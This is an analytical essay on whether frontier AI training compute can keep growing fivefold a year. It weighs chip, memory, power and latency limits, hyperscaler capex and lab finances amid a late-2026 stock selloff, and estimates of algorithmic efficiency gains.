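Packaging (mounting each processor and its memory on a shared base) and memory production limited the supply of chips more than making the processors did. Manufacturers planned to expand both. Epoch AI's central estimate was that a developer could devote 100 million H100-equivalents to training, enough for 9 × 10^29 FLOP.

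The supply of AI chips has grown fast. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC made one to two million of Nvidia's H100 chips in 2024, and by the end of 2025 the industry had sold a total of about 20 million H100-equivalents. The computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from sixfold in 2023. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips, Rubin. Shipments of Google's TPU chips have not slowed. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that Broadcom shipped 2 million H100-equivalents of them in the third quarter of 2026, twice as many as in the second.

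If the world's stock also grows 2.5-fold a year, it will reach about 390 million H100-equivalents by early 2029. A six-month run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP would then need 21 million, or 5% of the total, on the same assumptions about speed. If the stock only doubles each year, it would need 11%. These shares would be several times larger if the run were as short as those of 2025. Even so, the supply of chips looks like less of a constraint than it did in 2024.

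Memory is a more immediate problem. A model's parameters are stored in high-bandwidth memory, stacks of chips beside the processor, and the processor has to read them before it can compute anything. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) uses the example of Kimi K2.6, a Chinese open model with a trillion parameters of half a byte each. The system must read all 500 gigabytes to write one token for each user. A rack of 72 Nvidia GB200 chips moves 576 terabytes a second, so in theory the read takes about 0.9 milliseconds, and the arithmetic units may have little to do for most of that time. Serving more users at once gives them more work per read, but for fairly short requests, arithmetic becomes the bottleneck only at about 870 simultaneous users per rack.

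This limit affects pretraining less, because the model processes many tokens for each read of its parameters. Reinforcement learning faces the same limit as ordinary use, since the model has to generate its attempts one token at a time.

The total memory bandwidth of AI chips has been growing 4.1-fold a year, faster than their computing power, but memory has become expensive. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts it at nearly two-thirds of the cost of an AI chip's components in May 2026. The price of one type of ordinary computer memory rose from $110 to $415 between May and December 2025, according to the developer Martin Alderson, who expects relief only when new factories open in 2028. That is indirect evidence about the memory in AI chips, though the same few manufacturers supply both kinds.

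### Electric power and the grid

Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that a training run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP would need nearly 6 gigawatts of power in 2030. It based this on Meta's training run for Llama 3.1 405B, which used 4 × 10^25 FLOP and 16,000 H100s. Each H100 needed about 1,700 watts, including its share of networking and cooling, for a total of 27 megawatts. The larger run would use 5,000 times as much compute, but Epoch AI expected chips to become four times as efficient by 2030, 8-bit arithmetic to double that efficiency, and the run to last three times as long. Together, these changes would reduce the power needed by a factor of 24, to about 200 times Meta's.

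Epoch AI assumed that the power capacity of US data centres would grow 15% a year, from 40 gigawatts to 90. Other uses would take 60 gigawatts, leaving 30 for AI. If the best-supplied company had a third of this and used 80% of its share for one training run, it could draw 8 gigawatts, spread over many sites. That is only slightly more than the run needs, which is why Epoch AI found power to be the tightest limit.

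AI companies have since obtained power much faster than this calculation allowed. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) reports that OpenAI, the only frontier laboratory that discloses its capacity in these terms, had 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Some outside forecasts give OpenAI and Anthropic 5 to 6 gigawatts each by the end of 2026. Together they would have over a third of what the 2024 calculation allowed for all AI in the United States in 2030, although part of their capacity may be abroad. OpenAI internally forecasts a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts for 2027. If it reaches that, it will pass the 8 gigawatts about three years early, though it will need much of that power to serve customers.

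Companies have managed this partly by arranging their own power instead of waiting for the grid. Colossus 1 used mobile generators because the local network couldn't supply enough power, according to Epoch AI's *AI Supercomputers*. Amazon contracted for up to 960 megawatts from a nuclear plant next to its Pennsylvania campus, though two utilities objected that the arrangement let it avoid paying its share of grid costs. Recent power stations of over 3 gigawatts took around five years to build, but the 2024 study found that developers could add gas or solar power within three to five years of deciding to. It estimated that powering the chips costs about 40% as much as the chips themselves. A company that can afford the chips can probably afford the power too, so a shortage of electricity is more likely to delay particular sites than to limit the industry as a whole.

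Chips have also become more efficient. Since mid-2024, the record for electrical power at a single site has doubled every ten months, while the record for computing capacity has doubled every seven months. The difference implies that computing capacity per watt rose about 1.4-fold a year, somewhat faster than the 1.28-fold annual rise in the 2024 study.

### Delays within a training run

A training run also has a speed limit that extra chips can't remove. The model processes a batch of examples layer by layer, then works back through the layers to calculate corrections before starting the next batch. Each cycle takes a minimum time, partly because signals must pass between chips. If the minimum were two seconds, a six-month run could fit in about 8 million updates, however many chips shared the work. Developers can put more examples into each batch, but beyond a "critical batch size" the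 extra examples improve each update less and less. Larger models make the problem worse because they need more steps in sequence.

Epoch AI thought delays within training would stop runs from growing past a limit somewhere between 3 × 10^30 and 10^32 FLOP, well beyond the size that power and chips would allow. Reinforcement learning adds another delay, because a model can't learn from an attempt until it is finished. At 35 tokens a second, an attempt of 100,000 tokens takes about 48 minutes. More chips allow more attempts in parallel but don't shorten each one.

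Training across several sites increases delays and requires very fast links between them. The 2024 study found that if link speeds follow the existing trend, reaching 4 to 20 petabits a second, they could support training runs of 3 × 10^29 FLOP or more. Amin Tootoonchian, OpenAI's chief system architect, said in remarks quoted by Lockwood that the company had to use several clusters for GPT-4.5 because no single one was large enough. He did not say how far apart they were. In June 2026, Epoch AI described clusters that join several campuses as uncommon and said they had been publicly demonstrated only below frontier scale. If fivefold growth continues past 2027, it will depend on a technique with very little public record at frontier scale.

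### Why larger projects take longer

Epoch AI made a different argument for a slowdown in 2025. Even if the world can supply enough chips and power, a developer that wants much more compute has to wait longer for it:

| What the developer has to do | Investment in compute | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rent chips | Under $30 million | Almost none |
| Buy chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About half a year |
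| Build a data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| Build a very large data centre or a power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| Upgrade a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Build a new leading-edge chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

Lead time, from planning a project to releasing the model, grows by roughly a year with every tenfold increase in compute. Investors are unlikely to pay for a thousandfold expansion at once because the returns are too uncertain, so they fund a smaller step, wait to see what the resulting products earn, and then decide on the next. Longer lead times mean a longer wait for that information. If the first tenfold step takes three years, the next four and the one after that five, annual growth in compute would fall from 2.2-fold to 1.8-fold and then 1.6-fold. The alternative is to commit earlier. A company that wants chips from a new factory in 2030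 has to order the factory by about 2026, before anyone knows what the models of 2028 will earn.

Epoch AI raised several objections to its own argument. It noted that xAI built Colossus 1 in 122 days, while a project of that size usually takes one to two years. Developers can also apply for permits before they have the money, and better tests might let investors judge a model's value before its release.

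So far the objections to the lead-time argument have held up better than its forecast. The argument assumed that OpenAI's compute was growing about 2.2-fold a year, but Epoch AI now finds that OpenAI's spending on compute is growing threefold a year and Anthropic's fourfold. In November 2025, Epoch AI (2025) reported that companies could build gigawatt-scale data centres in two years or less. The argument cited Hyperion as a project for late 2029 or 2030, but Epoch AI's more recent data show it reaching 3.7 million H100-equivalents in January 2028. Money and urgency have evidently shortened the lead times in the middle rows of the table. They have not yet done the same for new chip factories, which are likely to matter most at the end of the decade.

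### The chips that frontier laboratories don't yet use

A frontier developer can grow faster than the chip industry while other companies hold most of the chips. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI used 20 to 30% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. Including the frontier labs at Google and Meta, the share was probably still under half. The rest ran other workloads, including recommendation systems, smaller developers' models, and image and video generators.

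These are Epoch AI's estimates for December 2025:

| Laboratory | H100-equivalents in use | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.7 million | 1.3–2.2 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.6 million | 1.0–2.5 million |
| Anthropic | 1.2 million | 0.8–1.7 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.0 million | 0.6–1.6 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.6 million | 0.55–0.7 million |

OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their computing power from cloud companies, so they can expand by outbidding other tenants. OpenAI's computing power quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025, while the world's roughly tripled in 2025. If OpenAI and Anthropic together started with 20% of the world's computing power and kept quadrupling theirs each year while the world's total tripled, they would have 40% after two and a half years and about 80% after five. From then on they could grow no faster than the industry unless spending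 on new chips more than doubled every year, which investors might not fund.

Laboratories can also move compute internally. About half of OpenAI's compute in 2025 served its users. The rest went to research and development, where, as Denain and Wu explain, the final training run comes only after many experiments, test models and rounds of synthetic data. If a laboratory doubled its share of the world's chips and tripled the fraction of its own chips used for its largest run, that run would become six times as large with no growth in world supply. If supply meanwhile grew 2.5-fold a year, fivefold annual growth in the largest run would outpace it by a factor of two each year. The sixfold increase could cover that gap for a little over two and a half years, or from mid-2025 to early 2028. If supply tripled each year, it could do so until about the end of 2028. Epoch AI was more cautious in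 2025 and expected such shifts to sustain fivefold growth for another one or two years. The larger run would also take chips away from the experiments that produce better methods.

### Competition from users

Developers need the same chips to train models and to serve customers. Lennart Heim, a co-founder of Epoch AI, points out in Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch—and how will it affect chatbots?* that larger models need more computing power for both.

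In its study of Kimi K2.6, Epoch AI estimated that the world's newest Nvidia chips could have produced 20 billion tokens of text a second at the end of 2025 if requests were 8,000 tokens long. The figure fell to 6 billion for requests of 25,000 tokens and 500 million for requests of 128,000, a length typical of some agents that work through large amounts of code. Epoch put demand at between 200 million and 4 billion tokens a second. Demand was growing about tenfold a year and capacity 3.4-fold, so the ratio of demand to capacity was almost tripling each year. At those rates, the upper estimate of demand would overtake capacity in about a year and a half even if every request were short. For the longest requests, that estimate was already eight times capacity.

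These figures are rough because most of the evidence on demand comes from token counts at a few companies, which don't show how large a model produced the tokens, and because the chips in the estimate make up only about 40% of world supply. Capacity for agents has grown faster than expected, by 4.6-fold in the year to late 2026 according to Epoch AI, but that is less than half the estimated growth in demand. Prices also suggest a real shortage. The hourly cost of renting an AI chip rose about 30% in the first months of 2026, and Anthropic agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year for Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2.

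A chip shortage could increase or reduce the computing power used for training. High prices bring in revenue that developers can spend on more chips, but chips used for training can't serve paying customers at the same time. The shortage also gives developers a reason to prefer smaller models, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.

### How long fivefold growth could last

From Grok 4's 5 × 10^26 FLOP in mid-2025, a run of 2 × 10^29 requires a 400-fold increase. At fivefold growth that takes 3.7 years (log 400 divided by log 5), until early 2029. Slower growth gives later dates:

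| Growth of the largest run | Reaches 2 × 10^29 FLOP | Largest run at the end of 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Fivefold a year | Early 2029 | 3.5 × 10^30 |
| Fourfold a year | Autumn 2029 | 1.0 × 10^30 |
| Fivefold to the end of 2027, then 2.5-fold | Early 2030 | 4.4 × 10^29 |
| Threefold a year | End of 2030 | 2.1 × 10^29 |
| 2.5-fold a year | Early 2032 | 7.7 × 10^28 |

The 2024 study judged a training run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP feasible for 2030, and supplies will be smaller in early 2029 than in 2030. Fivefold growth to the end of 2030 would exceed even the study's highest estimate for power. That estimate now looks too low, but a developer would also need about 370 million H100-equivalents for six months, almost as many as the world would have in early 2029.

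The third row fits the evidence best. In it, laboratories' computing power grows faster than the industry's until their reserve runs low, and then at the industry's pace. They would still end the decade with training runs almost 900 times as large as Grok 4's, close to the thousandfold increase that Epoch AI projected in *AI in 2030*. But growth would slow from fivefold a year to 2.5-fold, which cuts the number of doublings a year by 43%, from 2.3 to 1.3. If capability follows compute as closely as in the model of Whitfill and colleagues, a time horizon that doubled every four months in 2027 would double about every seven months once research had adjusted.

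## Will investors keep paying for growth?

Even if factories can make enough chips, someone has to pay for them, usually long before the chips bring in any revenue. Investors supplied record sums in 2026, but by November many were selling.

### What the largest companies spend

Capital expenditure, or capex, is spending on long-lived assets. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta now spend most of theirs on chips and the data centres that house them. Their combined capex was about $250 billion in 2024 and, by the Financial Times' count, about $410 billion in 2025. Fitzgerald's *Follow the CAPEX* (2026) puts their plans for 2026 at $720–740 billion. They spent over $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier.

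Free cash flow is the cash a company's operations bring in, minus its capex. The free cash flow figures in the table come from Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, which relays Financial Times reporting. The cloud figures also draw on The Business Times' *Alphabet shares fall after revenue miss, cash burn worsens* (2026) and, for Microsoft's Azure, ynet's *אלפבית פספסה התחזיות לרבעון ושרפה מזומנים בקצב גבוה*.

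| Company | Capex planned for 2026 | Free cash flow, Q3 2026 | Cloud revenue, Q3 2026 | Growth over a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $220 billion | −$33.5 billion | $46 billion | 39% |
| Alphabet | $195–205 billion | −$9.1 billion | $30.7 billion | 103% |
| Microsoft | $170 billion | $18.6 billion | $33.2 billion | 48% |
| Meta | $135–145 billion | −$2.1 billion | – | – |

These companies used to pay for data centres out of their profits with plenty to spare. *Yapay zekâ için servet harcadılar! 9 ayda 497 milyar dolarlık yatırım* (2026) reports that capex took 64% of the four companies' operating cash in the first nine months of 2025 and almost all of it, $497 billion out of $498 billion, in the same months of 2026. (Fitzgerald's count is higher, at over $515 billion.) Alphabet and Meta stopped buying back shares, on which they had spent over $66 billion a year earlier. LaC News24's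 *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026) reports that the four companies and Oracle also issued $218 billion of bonds.

Companies plan to spend even more in 2027. Alphabet expects a significant increase, and Bank of America thinks the big data-centre operators could spend up to $1.16 trillion, about $163 billion more than their operations would bring in. SpaceX, which owns the Colossus sites, plans to spend $278 billion on them in 2027, after total investment of $88 billion in 2026.

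Growth like this has to slow before 2030. If the four companies kept raising capex by 78% a year, as they plan to in 2026, they would spend $7.3 trillion in 2030, equal to about 6% of the world's economic output in 2025. No mainstream forecast is that high. The European Central Bank (ECB) cites forecasts of about $5.5 trillion in total by 2030, according to Croucher's *The AI crash is what the revolution needs* (2026). If that total includes spending from 2026 onward, it leaves roughly $1.2 trillion a year from 2027 to 2030, about what Bank of America expects for 2027, so these forecasts may imply almost no growth after 2027.

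### What OpenAI and Anthropic earn

Until autumn 2026, outsiders knew Anthropic's and OpenAI's revenue mainly from run rates, which scale recent revenue up to a full year. Reuters got Anthropic's July figure from one unnamed source, and Axios got OpenAI's September figure from unnamed sources.

| Date | Company | Run rate | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2025 | OpenAI | Over $20 billion | Confirmed by its finance chief |
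| May 2026 | Anthropic | Over $47 billion | Confirmed by the company |
| End of July 2026 | Anthropic | Over $65 billion | Sourced |
| August 2026 | OpenAI | Over $40 billion | Press report |
| Late September 2026 | OpenAI | Nearly $70 billion | Sourced |

OpenAI's last two figures would imply growth of up to 75% in seven weeks, so they may not measure the same thing. A run rate is also well above booked revenue when a company is growing quickly. OpenAI booked only $13.07 billion in revenue in 2025 and made an operating loss of $20.92 billion. Those figures come from audited accounts that the writer Ed Zitron obtained and the Financial Times verified, according to *Anthropic, Adding It Up* by Cape Fear Advisors.

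Anthropic published its accounts on 26 October in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its stock market listing, and added third-quarter results in November. Revenue was $4.6 billion in all of 2025, then about $4.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026, $11.6 billion in the second and $17.0 billion in the third. The third-quarter figure annualises to $68 billion, which is consistent with the July run rate. But quarterly growth fell from almost 150% in the second quarter to 47% in the third.

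Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) reports that Anthropic had a net loss of $104 billion over nine months, but about $94 billion of that was an accounting charge on notes that investors can exchange for shares. The notes gained value as Anthropic did, and accounting rules count that increase as a loss. The operating result is more informative because it leaves this charge out. Rijo's *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (2026) reports that Anthropic went from an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter to an operating loss of $567 million in the third. A Bloomberg report gave an adjusted operating margin of 11% for the third quarter, while the filing shows −3%, so the margin depends on which costs the company leaves out.

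Serving customers is very profitable. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) estimates that in the first half of 2026, Anthropic kept 85 cents of each dollar of revenue after paying to run Claude for customers, and 66 cents after also paying for marketing and partners' fees. A year earlier, those figures were 12 cents and 2 cents. Training, research and internal use took about two-thirds of its compute bill and were the main reason it still made an operating loss in the first half of 2026.

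### The investment loop

Better models bring in revenue, and that revenue and the hope of more attract capital, which buys the compute for the next models. In February 2026, Anthropic raised $30 billion at a valuation of $380 billion. In May, with its revenue run rate above $47 billion, it raised another $65 billion at $965 billion. According to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026), the November listing and a related private share sale brought in over $107 billion at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion. The offer price valued the company nearer $1.1 trillion by Observer's method, which counts only shares outstanding.

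The loop can also work against a company. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, attributes the slower third quarter mainly to a period when Anthropic's models compared badly with OpenAI's, and expects growth to recover with Claude Opus 5.5. If he is right, customers respond to a difference in quality within months. Compute contracts take far longer to adjust. Kahn points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (2026) that Anthropic's customers can leave at any time, but the company still has to pay its suppliers.

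Anthropic's amended filing lists $900.9 billion of purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for computing. Press reports on the original filing gave totals from $542 billion to about $800 billion, presumably because they counted different contracts. Of the $900.9 billion, $70.7 billion is due in the year to September 2027 and $451.6 billion before the end of 2030, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). Anthropic has also agreed to deals worth a further $150–175 billion that do not fix the amount it must spend, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* (2026).

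Anthropic buys much of its capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, so it has to guess how much customers will want. In the second quarter of 2026, its revenue was $2.08 for each dollar it spent on compute, up from $0.40 in early 2025. To match that ratio on the $70.7 billion, it would need revenue of $147 billion in the year to September 2027, which would require growth of about a third every quarter. Revenue grew faster than that in the third quarter of 2026, but if growth slows by as much again, Anthropic will fall well short.

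### The revenue that one year of capex needs

A simple calculation shows how much revenue it takes to justify a given amount of capex. Suppose the equipment lasts n years and investors want a return r. The owner must then recover a fixed fraction of the cost every year:

fraction = r / (1 − (1 + r)^(−n))

Earning a 10% return over five years requires recovering 26.4% of the investment each year. Dividing that amount by the margin (the share of revenue left to pay for the equipment after electricity, staff and other running costs) gives the revenue needed. At a 60% margin, the $730 billion invested in 2026 would require revenue of $321 billion a year for five years.

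| Equipment lasts | Revenue needed at a 60% margin | At a 40% margin |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years | $489 billion a year | $734 billion a year |
| 5 years | $321 billion a year | $481 billion a year |
| 8 years | $228 billion a year | $342 billion a year |

Asset life is the most uncertain input. Buildings and power lines last for decades, but a chip can become uncompetitive within a few years because newer ones do the same work for less money and electricity. Shortening the assumed life from five years to three raises the revenue needed by 52%, while raising the required return from 10% to 18% adds only 21%.

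This revenue would pay for only one year's investment, and the next year's investment needs additional revenue. Under the five-year, 60% assumptions, 2025 capex required about $180 billion of additional annual revenue. In the year to the third quarter of 2026, the three large cloud businesses together added about $157 billion, annualised. That is close to the requirement, given that some of the capex also supports advertising and Amazon's warehouses. But 2026 capex requires another $321 billion, and Bank of America's figure for 2027 would require $511 billion more. To keep up, the cloud businesses would have to add twice that $157 billion in the next year and over three times as much as that $157 billion in the year after.

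Adding OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue to the cloud companies' revenue would count some money twice. The two laboratories rent their computing power from those companies, and 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came through Amazon, Google and Microsoft.

### Cheaper answers, larger bills

AI is getting cheaper in some ways and more expensive in others. Anthropic says Opus 5.5 costs about 40% less per task than Opus 5, and Fable 5.1 costs about 25% less than Fable 5 on typical workloads. Both savings came from lower prices and more efficient models. A customer who wants only last year's quality therefore pays less each year.

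But the cost of a task also depends on how many tokens it uses, and the most capable systems use enormous numbers. If the price per token falls by three-quarters while an agent uses 20 times as many tokens as a chatbot, the task costs five times as much. At an illustrative $10 per million tokens, the 100 billion tokens that OpenAI's models generated for their Millennium Prize attempt would cost $1 million. Each token also costs more to produce in long tasks, because the same chips generate far fewer tokens per second when requests are long.

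After a 40% price cut, customers must buy 67% more to keep revenue level. So far they have bought far more than that, which is how Anthropic's revenue per dollar of compute could rise fivefold while prices fell. But a chip shortage has also helped. Anthropic says demand has consistently exceeded its compute, and a seller in that position has little reason to compete on price. Its margins might be lower after a year of plentiful chips.

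Falling prices also force developers to keep training new models. If Anthropic stopped, its research bill would shrink and its profits would jump, but rivals would soon offer the same quality for less. In Todd's pessimistic scenario, this price competition leaves developers without the money for the next increase in compute.

### The case for a correction

The selling began after the Nasdaq stock index peaked on 6 October. In mid-November the index fell 10% in a week, its steepest weekly drop since 2020, and by 25 November the main index of chip companies was 43% below its June record. Anthropic listed at $83 a share, closed its first day at $97 and fell below $74 within a week, according to CNA's *AI stock rout deepens, with Anthropic hitting $74* (2026).

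Falling share prices alone do not stop companies from building data centres, but a loss of credit can. Bonds of CoreWeave, which borrowed heavily to buy AI chips that it rents out, yielded almost 18% in late November, a rate at which few data centres would be profitable. Reuters reported in *AI stocks slide as investors weigh rising costs of infrastructure buildout* that the price of insurance against default by Oracle, Alphabet, SpaceX and CoreWeave had reached record highs. Alphabet can still borrow on far better terms than CoreWeave, but unlike two years ago, it now needs lenders.

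The ECB warns that companies hold some of their AI debt off their balance sheets, so outsiders cannot easily see who would bear the losses. It also says that "circular links" between suppliers and customers make the debt harder to judge, according to The Standard's *Has AI's honeymoon ended on Wall Street?* (2026).

Amazon, for example, both invests in Anthropic and sells it cloud computing, as Mint's *Explained* describes. It has invested $13 billion in Anthropic, may invest $20 billion more and has agreed to provide up to $15 billion in financing as Anthropic reaches targets for computing capacity. Anthropic must spend at least $110 billion with Amazon's cloud business by April 2036 or pay the difference. Some of Amazon's money will therefore return to it as revenue without any outside customer having paid. If Anthropic failed, Amazon would lose both a large customer and the value of its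 stake. Broadcom and Google, which also supply Anthropic, may together provide it with another $62 billion in financing, according to UA.News' *Anthropic commits to spend up to $567 billion on computing capacity* (2026).

However, the argument from circular deals is weaker than it looks. Even if Amazon provided all $48 billion, that would cover less than half of what Anthropic owes Amazon. The rest has to come from other investors or customers. *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books* (Hindustan Times, 2026) reports that the number of organisations paying Anthropic $100,000 or more a year rose from under 1,000 to nearly 12,000 in twelve months. Some of the selling also had little to do with demand for AI. Interest rates were rising, Nvidia's chief executive resigned over a scandal (the board has since reinstated him), and the Democrats won midterm elections that investors expected to bring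 tighter rules for data centres. Meanwhile, Nvidia reported quarterly revenue of $115.8 billion, more than double that of a year earlier.

Revenue growth is convincing evidence that customers want AI. It is weaker evidence that capex will keep growing at its recent rate, because revenue would have to accelerate just to keep pace with the spending companies have already planned. Croucher thinks AI can thrive even if many of the companies financing it falter. That may well be true of AI's usefulness, but data centres that survive a bankruptcy can run today's models for years without adding to the growth in compute that the next models depend on.

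### How a fall in investment would reach AI models

A financial shock in late 2026 would take a long time to affect the best models. Most of the data centres due in 2027 are already under construction. Reuters' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day* (2026) reports a UBS estimate that pauses in construction could threaten about 30% of the data-centre capacity due in the United States in 2028. Developers would then have smaller clusters than planned for their 2028 training runs, and users would notice the difference when those models came out, mostly in 2029.

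Anthropic could go a long time without raising more money. It had about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments in June, and the listing brought in roughly $100 billion more. Even with no revenue, that would pay for its committed compute until early 2029, assuming it had no other costs. Its fixed contracts worry shareholders, but they also guarantee it chips to train on, unless a supplier runs out of money first. Anthropic has agreed to spend up to $86 billion renting Nvidia chips from two smaller companies, Nscale and Lambda, and companies like these may be unable to build data centers if lenders demand 18% interest. OpenAI looks more exposed. It lost $1.60 for every dollar of revenue in 2025, has put off its own listing until next year and still has to raise money in a falling market.

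Computing power would also keep growing after a fall in capex, though more slowly, because new chips add to those already running. With capex growing 78% a year and hardware improving 1.4-fold, the computing power that companies buy each year grows about 2.5-fold, which matches Epoch AI's figure for chip sales. The table assumes that this pace lasts until the end of 2027, that capex reaches $1.2 trillion that year and that no chips are retired.

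| Capex after 2027 | Growth of installed computing power in 2028, 2029 and 2030 | Total growth over three years | Capex in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps growing 78% a year | 2.5-, 2.5- and 2.5-fold | 16-fold | $6.8 trillion |
| Stays level | 1.8-, 1.6- and 1.5-fold | 4.7-fold | $1.2 trillion |
| Halves, then stays level | 1.4-, 1.4- and 1.4-fold | 2.8-fold | $0.6 trillion |

The middle row is close to the forecasts the ECB cites, so it reflects fairly ordinary expectations rather than a crash. Yet by 2030 computing power would be growing only about 1.5-fold a year. If training runs grew at that rate and the rule of Whitfill and colleagues held, the time horizon would double about every 15 months once research had adjusted, compared with every seven months at 2.5-fold growth. A frontier laboratory could delay this slowdown by taking a larger share of the world's chips, which might become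 cheaper if weaker companies had to sell theirs.

The four large companies last updated their plans at the end of October, before the worst of the selling. They usually report again in late January, and their capex forecasts for 2027 will be better evidence of whether funding is becoming scarce than share prices are.

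## Can better methods and data offset slower growth in computing power?

After 2027, the compute in the largest training runs may grow only about 2.5-fold a year, or more slowly if capital spending levels off. Capability could still improve at its recent pace if developers learned to use compute more efficiently. Whether they can depends on how fast algorithmic efficiency is rising and whether it would keep rising with fewer new chips. In Tadepalli's simulations, knowing the rate of efficiency progress would resolve 45% of the uncertainty about a software explosion, while all the other inputs together would resolve 24%. Published estimates also disagree more about this rate than about any other input.

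### How analysts estimate efficiency

Models built with the same methods lie roughly along a rising line on a chart of capability against the logarithm of training compute. A better method shifts the line to the left, meaning that developers can reach the same capability with less compute. If they need only a third as much, the efficiency gain is threefold, and effective compute is three times the actual compute. "Methods" here includes training data, because most estimates can't separate better data from better algorithms.

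One way to measure the shift is to track how much less compute each new model needs to reach a fixed level of capability. Public data on compute is so sparse that a single pair of models can distort the result. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives the example of GPT-5, which came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed about as well with a fifth of the training compute. A line through those two models implies that efficiency improves fivefold a month, or about 244 million-fold (5^12) a year.

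Ho and colleagues instead fitted an equation to many models:

C = k × ln(F) + b

C is a model's capability score and F is its training compute. The slope k measures how much extra compute raises the score, and b measures the quality of the methods. The estimate of k, 0.168, is an average across three generations of Meta's Llama models, each of which came in several sizes trained the same way. Among frontier models, b rose by 0.297 a year. To get that rise from compute alone, a developer would have needed e^(0.297/0.168), or about six, times as much compute. The central estimate is therefore that efficiency grows sixfold a year.

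The weak point of this estimate is k, which measures how much extra compute improves capability. The Llama 2 models alone give a k of 0.20 and efficiency growth of fourfold a year, while the Llama 3.1 models give 0.12 and about twentyfold. A lower k implies faster efficiency growth because better methods then have to explain more of the progress. Across the three model families, plausible estimates of efficiency growth range from no improvement to fiftyfold a year.

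The most widely used estimate of algorithmic progress is threefold a year, from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024). The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on the risks of advanced AI, published a far higher estimate in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). Most of the ranges below are as Epoch AI reports them.

| Source | Efficiency growth per year | Range | What it covers |
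|---|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | 3-fold | 1.5–64 | Pretraining, 2012–2023 |
| Whitfill and colleagues | 3-fold | 2–40 | Mostly pretraining |
| Ho and colleagues | 6-fold | 1–50 | Mostly pretraining, frontier models |
| Epoch AI, best guess | 10-fold | 2–50 | All training |
| MIRI | 16- to 60-fold | 2–200 | Catching up with earlier models, 2023–2025 |

MIRI's figure is so high mainly because it measures catch-up, the speed at which later developers match a level that someone has already reached. For each level of capability, it drew a line through the models that set a new record for reaching it with the least compute. The median line fell 16-fold a year, and an average with subjective weights fell 60-fold. (The range in the table belongs to its forecast of twentyfold for the following year.)

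Later developers have an advantage over the leader because they can train a small model on a larger one's output, a technique called distillation. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of the original BERT model's capabilities with 3% of the training compute. The usual count of training compute leaves out what was used to train the larger model. Catch-up rates therefore show how quickly an ability spreads to poorer developers, but are weak evidence of how fast the frontier could advance on a fixed number of chips.

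The tenfold guess is higher than the older estimates because it includes post-training, on which there is little public data. Epoch AI estimates that early reasoning models gained as much on some science and mathematics tests as they would have from ten times the training compute.

The agreement on threefold is also weaker evidence than it looks. The 2024 estimate assumes that all developers have equally good methods at any given time. According to Epoch AI, Parker Whitfill has argued that this could bias the result in either direction, and that true growth might be as much as nine times slower. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* argues that several well-known figures of three- to fourfold measure different things, including the falling cost of running models, which it attributes mostly to distillation. In image recognition, *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022) found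 that estimates could vary about tenfold depending on whether the analyst chose an easy or a hard performance target.

### Methods that pay off only at scale

By an earlier estimate, better algorithms made pretraining about 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to trace where that gain came from. They trained small language models, changed one component at a time and measured how much compute each version needed to reach the same prediction error. Most modern components each saved less than half the compute. The modern components and the switch from LSTMs, the leading design before the transformer, together brought a 7.9-fold gain, much less than the 21.7-fold gain predicted by multiplying their separate effects.

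They then trained LSTMs and transformers at a range of sizes. The transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew with scale, from 7.9-fold at an easy error target to 29-fold at a harder one. Extrapolating this trend gives an advantage of about 77-fold at 2017 compute levels and roughly 350-fold at 2023 levels. A better balance between model size and data, which also helps more in larger runs, contributes another factor of 3.7. Including smaller improvements, the total gain is 3,360-fold, or 2.1-fold a year. The two changes whose benefits grow with compute account for 88% of that total on a logarithmic scale.

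A developer can therefore appear to be finding better methods every year when it is only using more compute. Gundlach and colleagues illustrate this with a series of increasingly large modern transformers that all use the same methods. The models' efficiency grows 63% a year when measured against LSTMs, but doesn't grow when measured against a plain transformer. If such a developer stopped adding compute, the apparent progress in methods would stop too.

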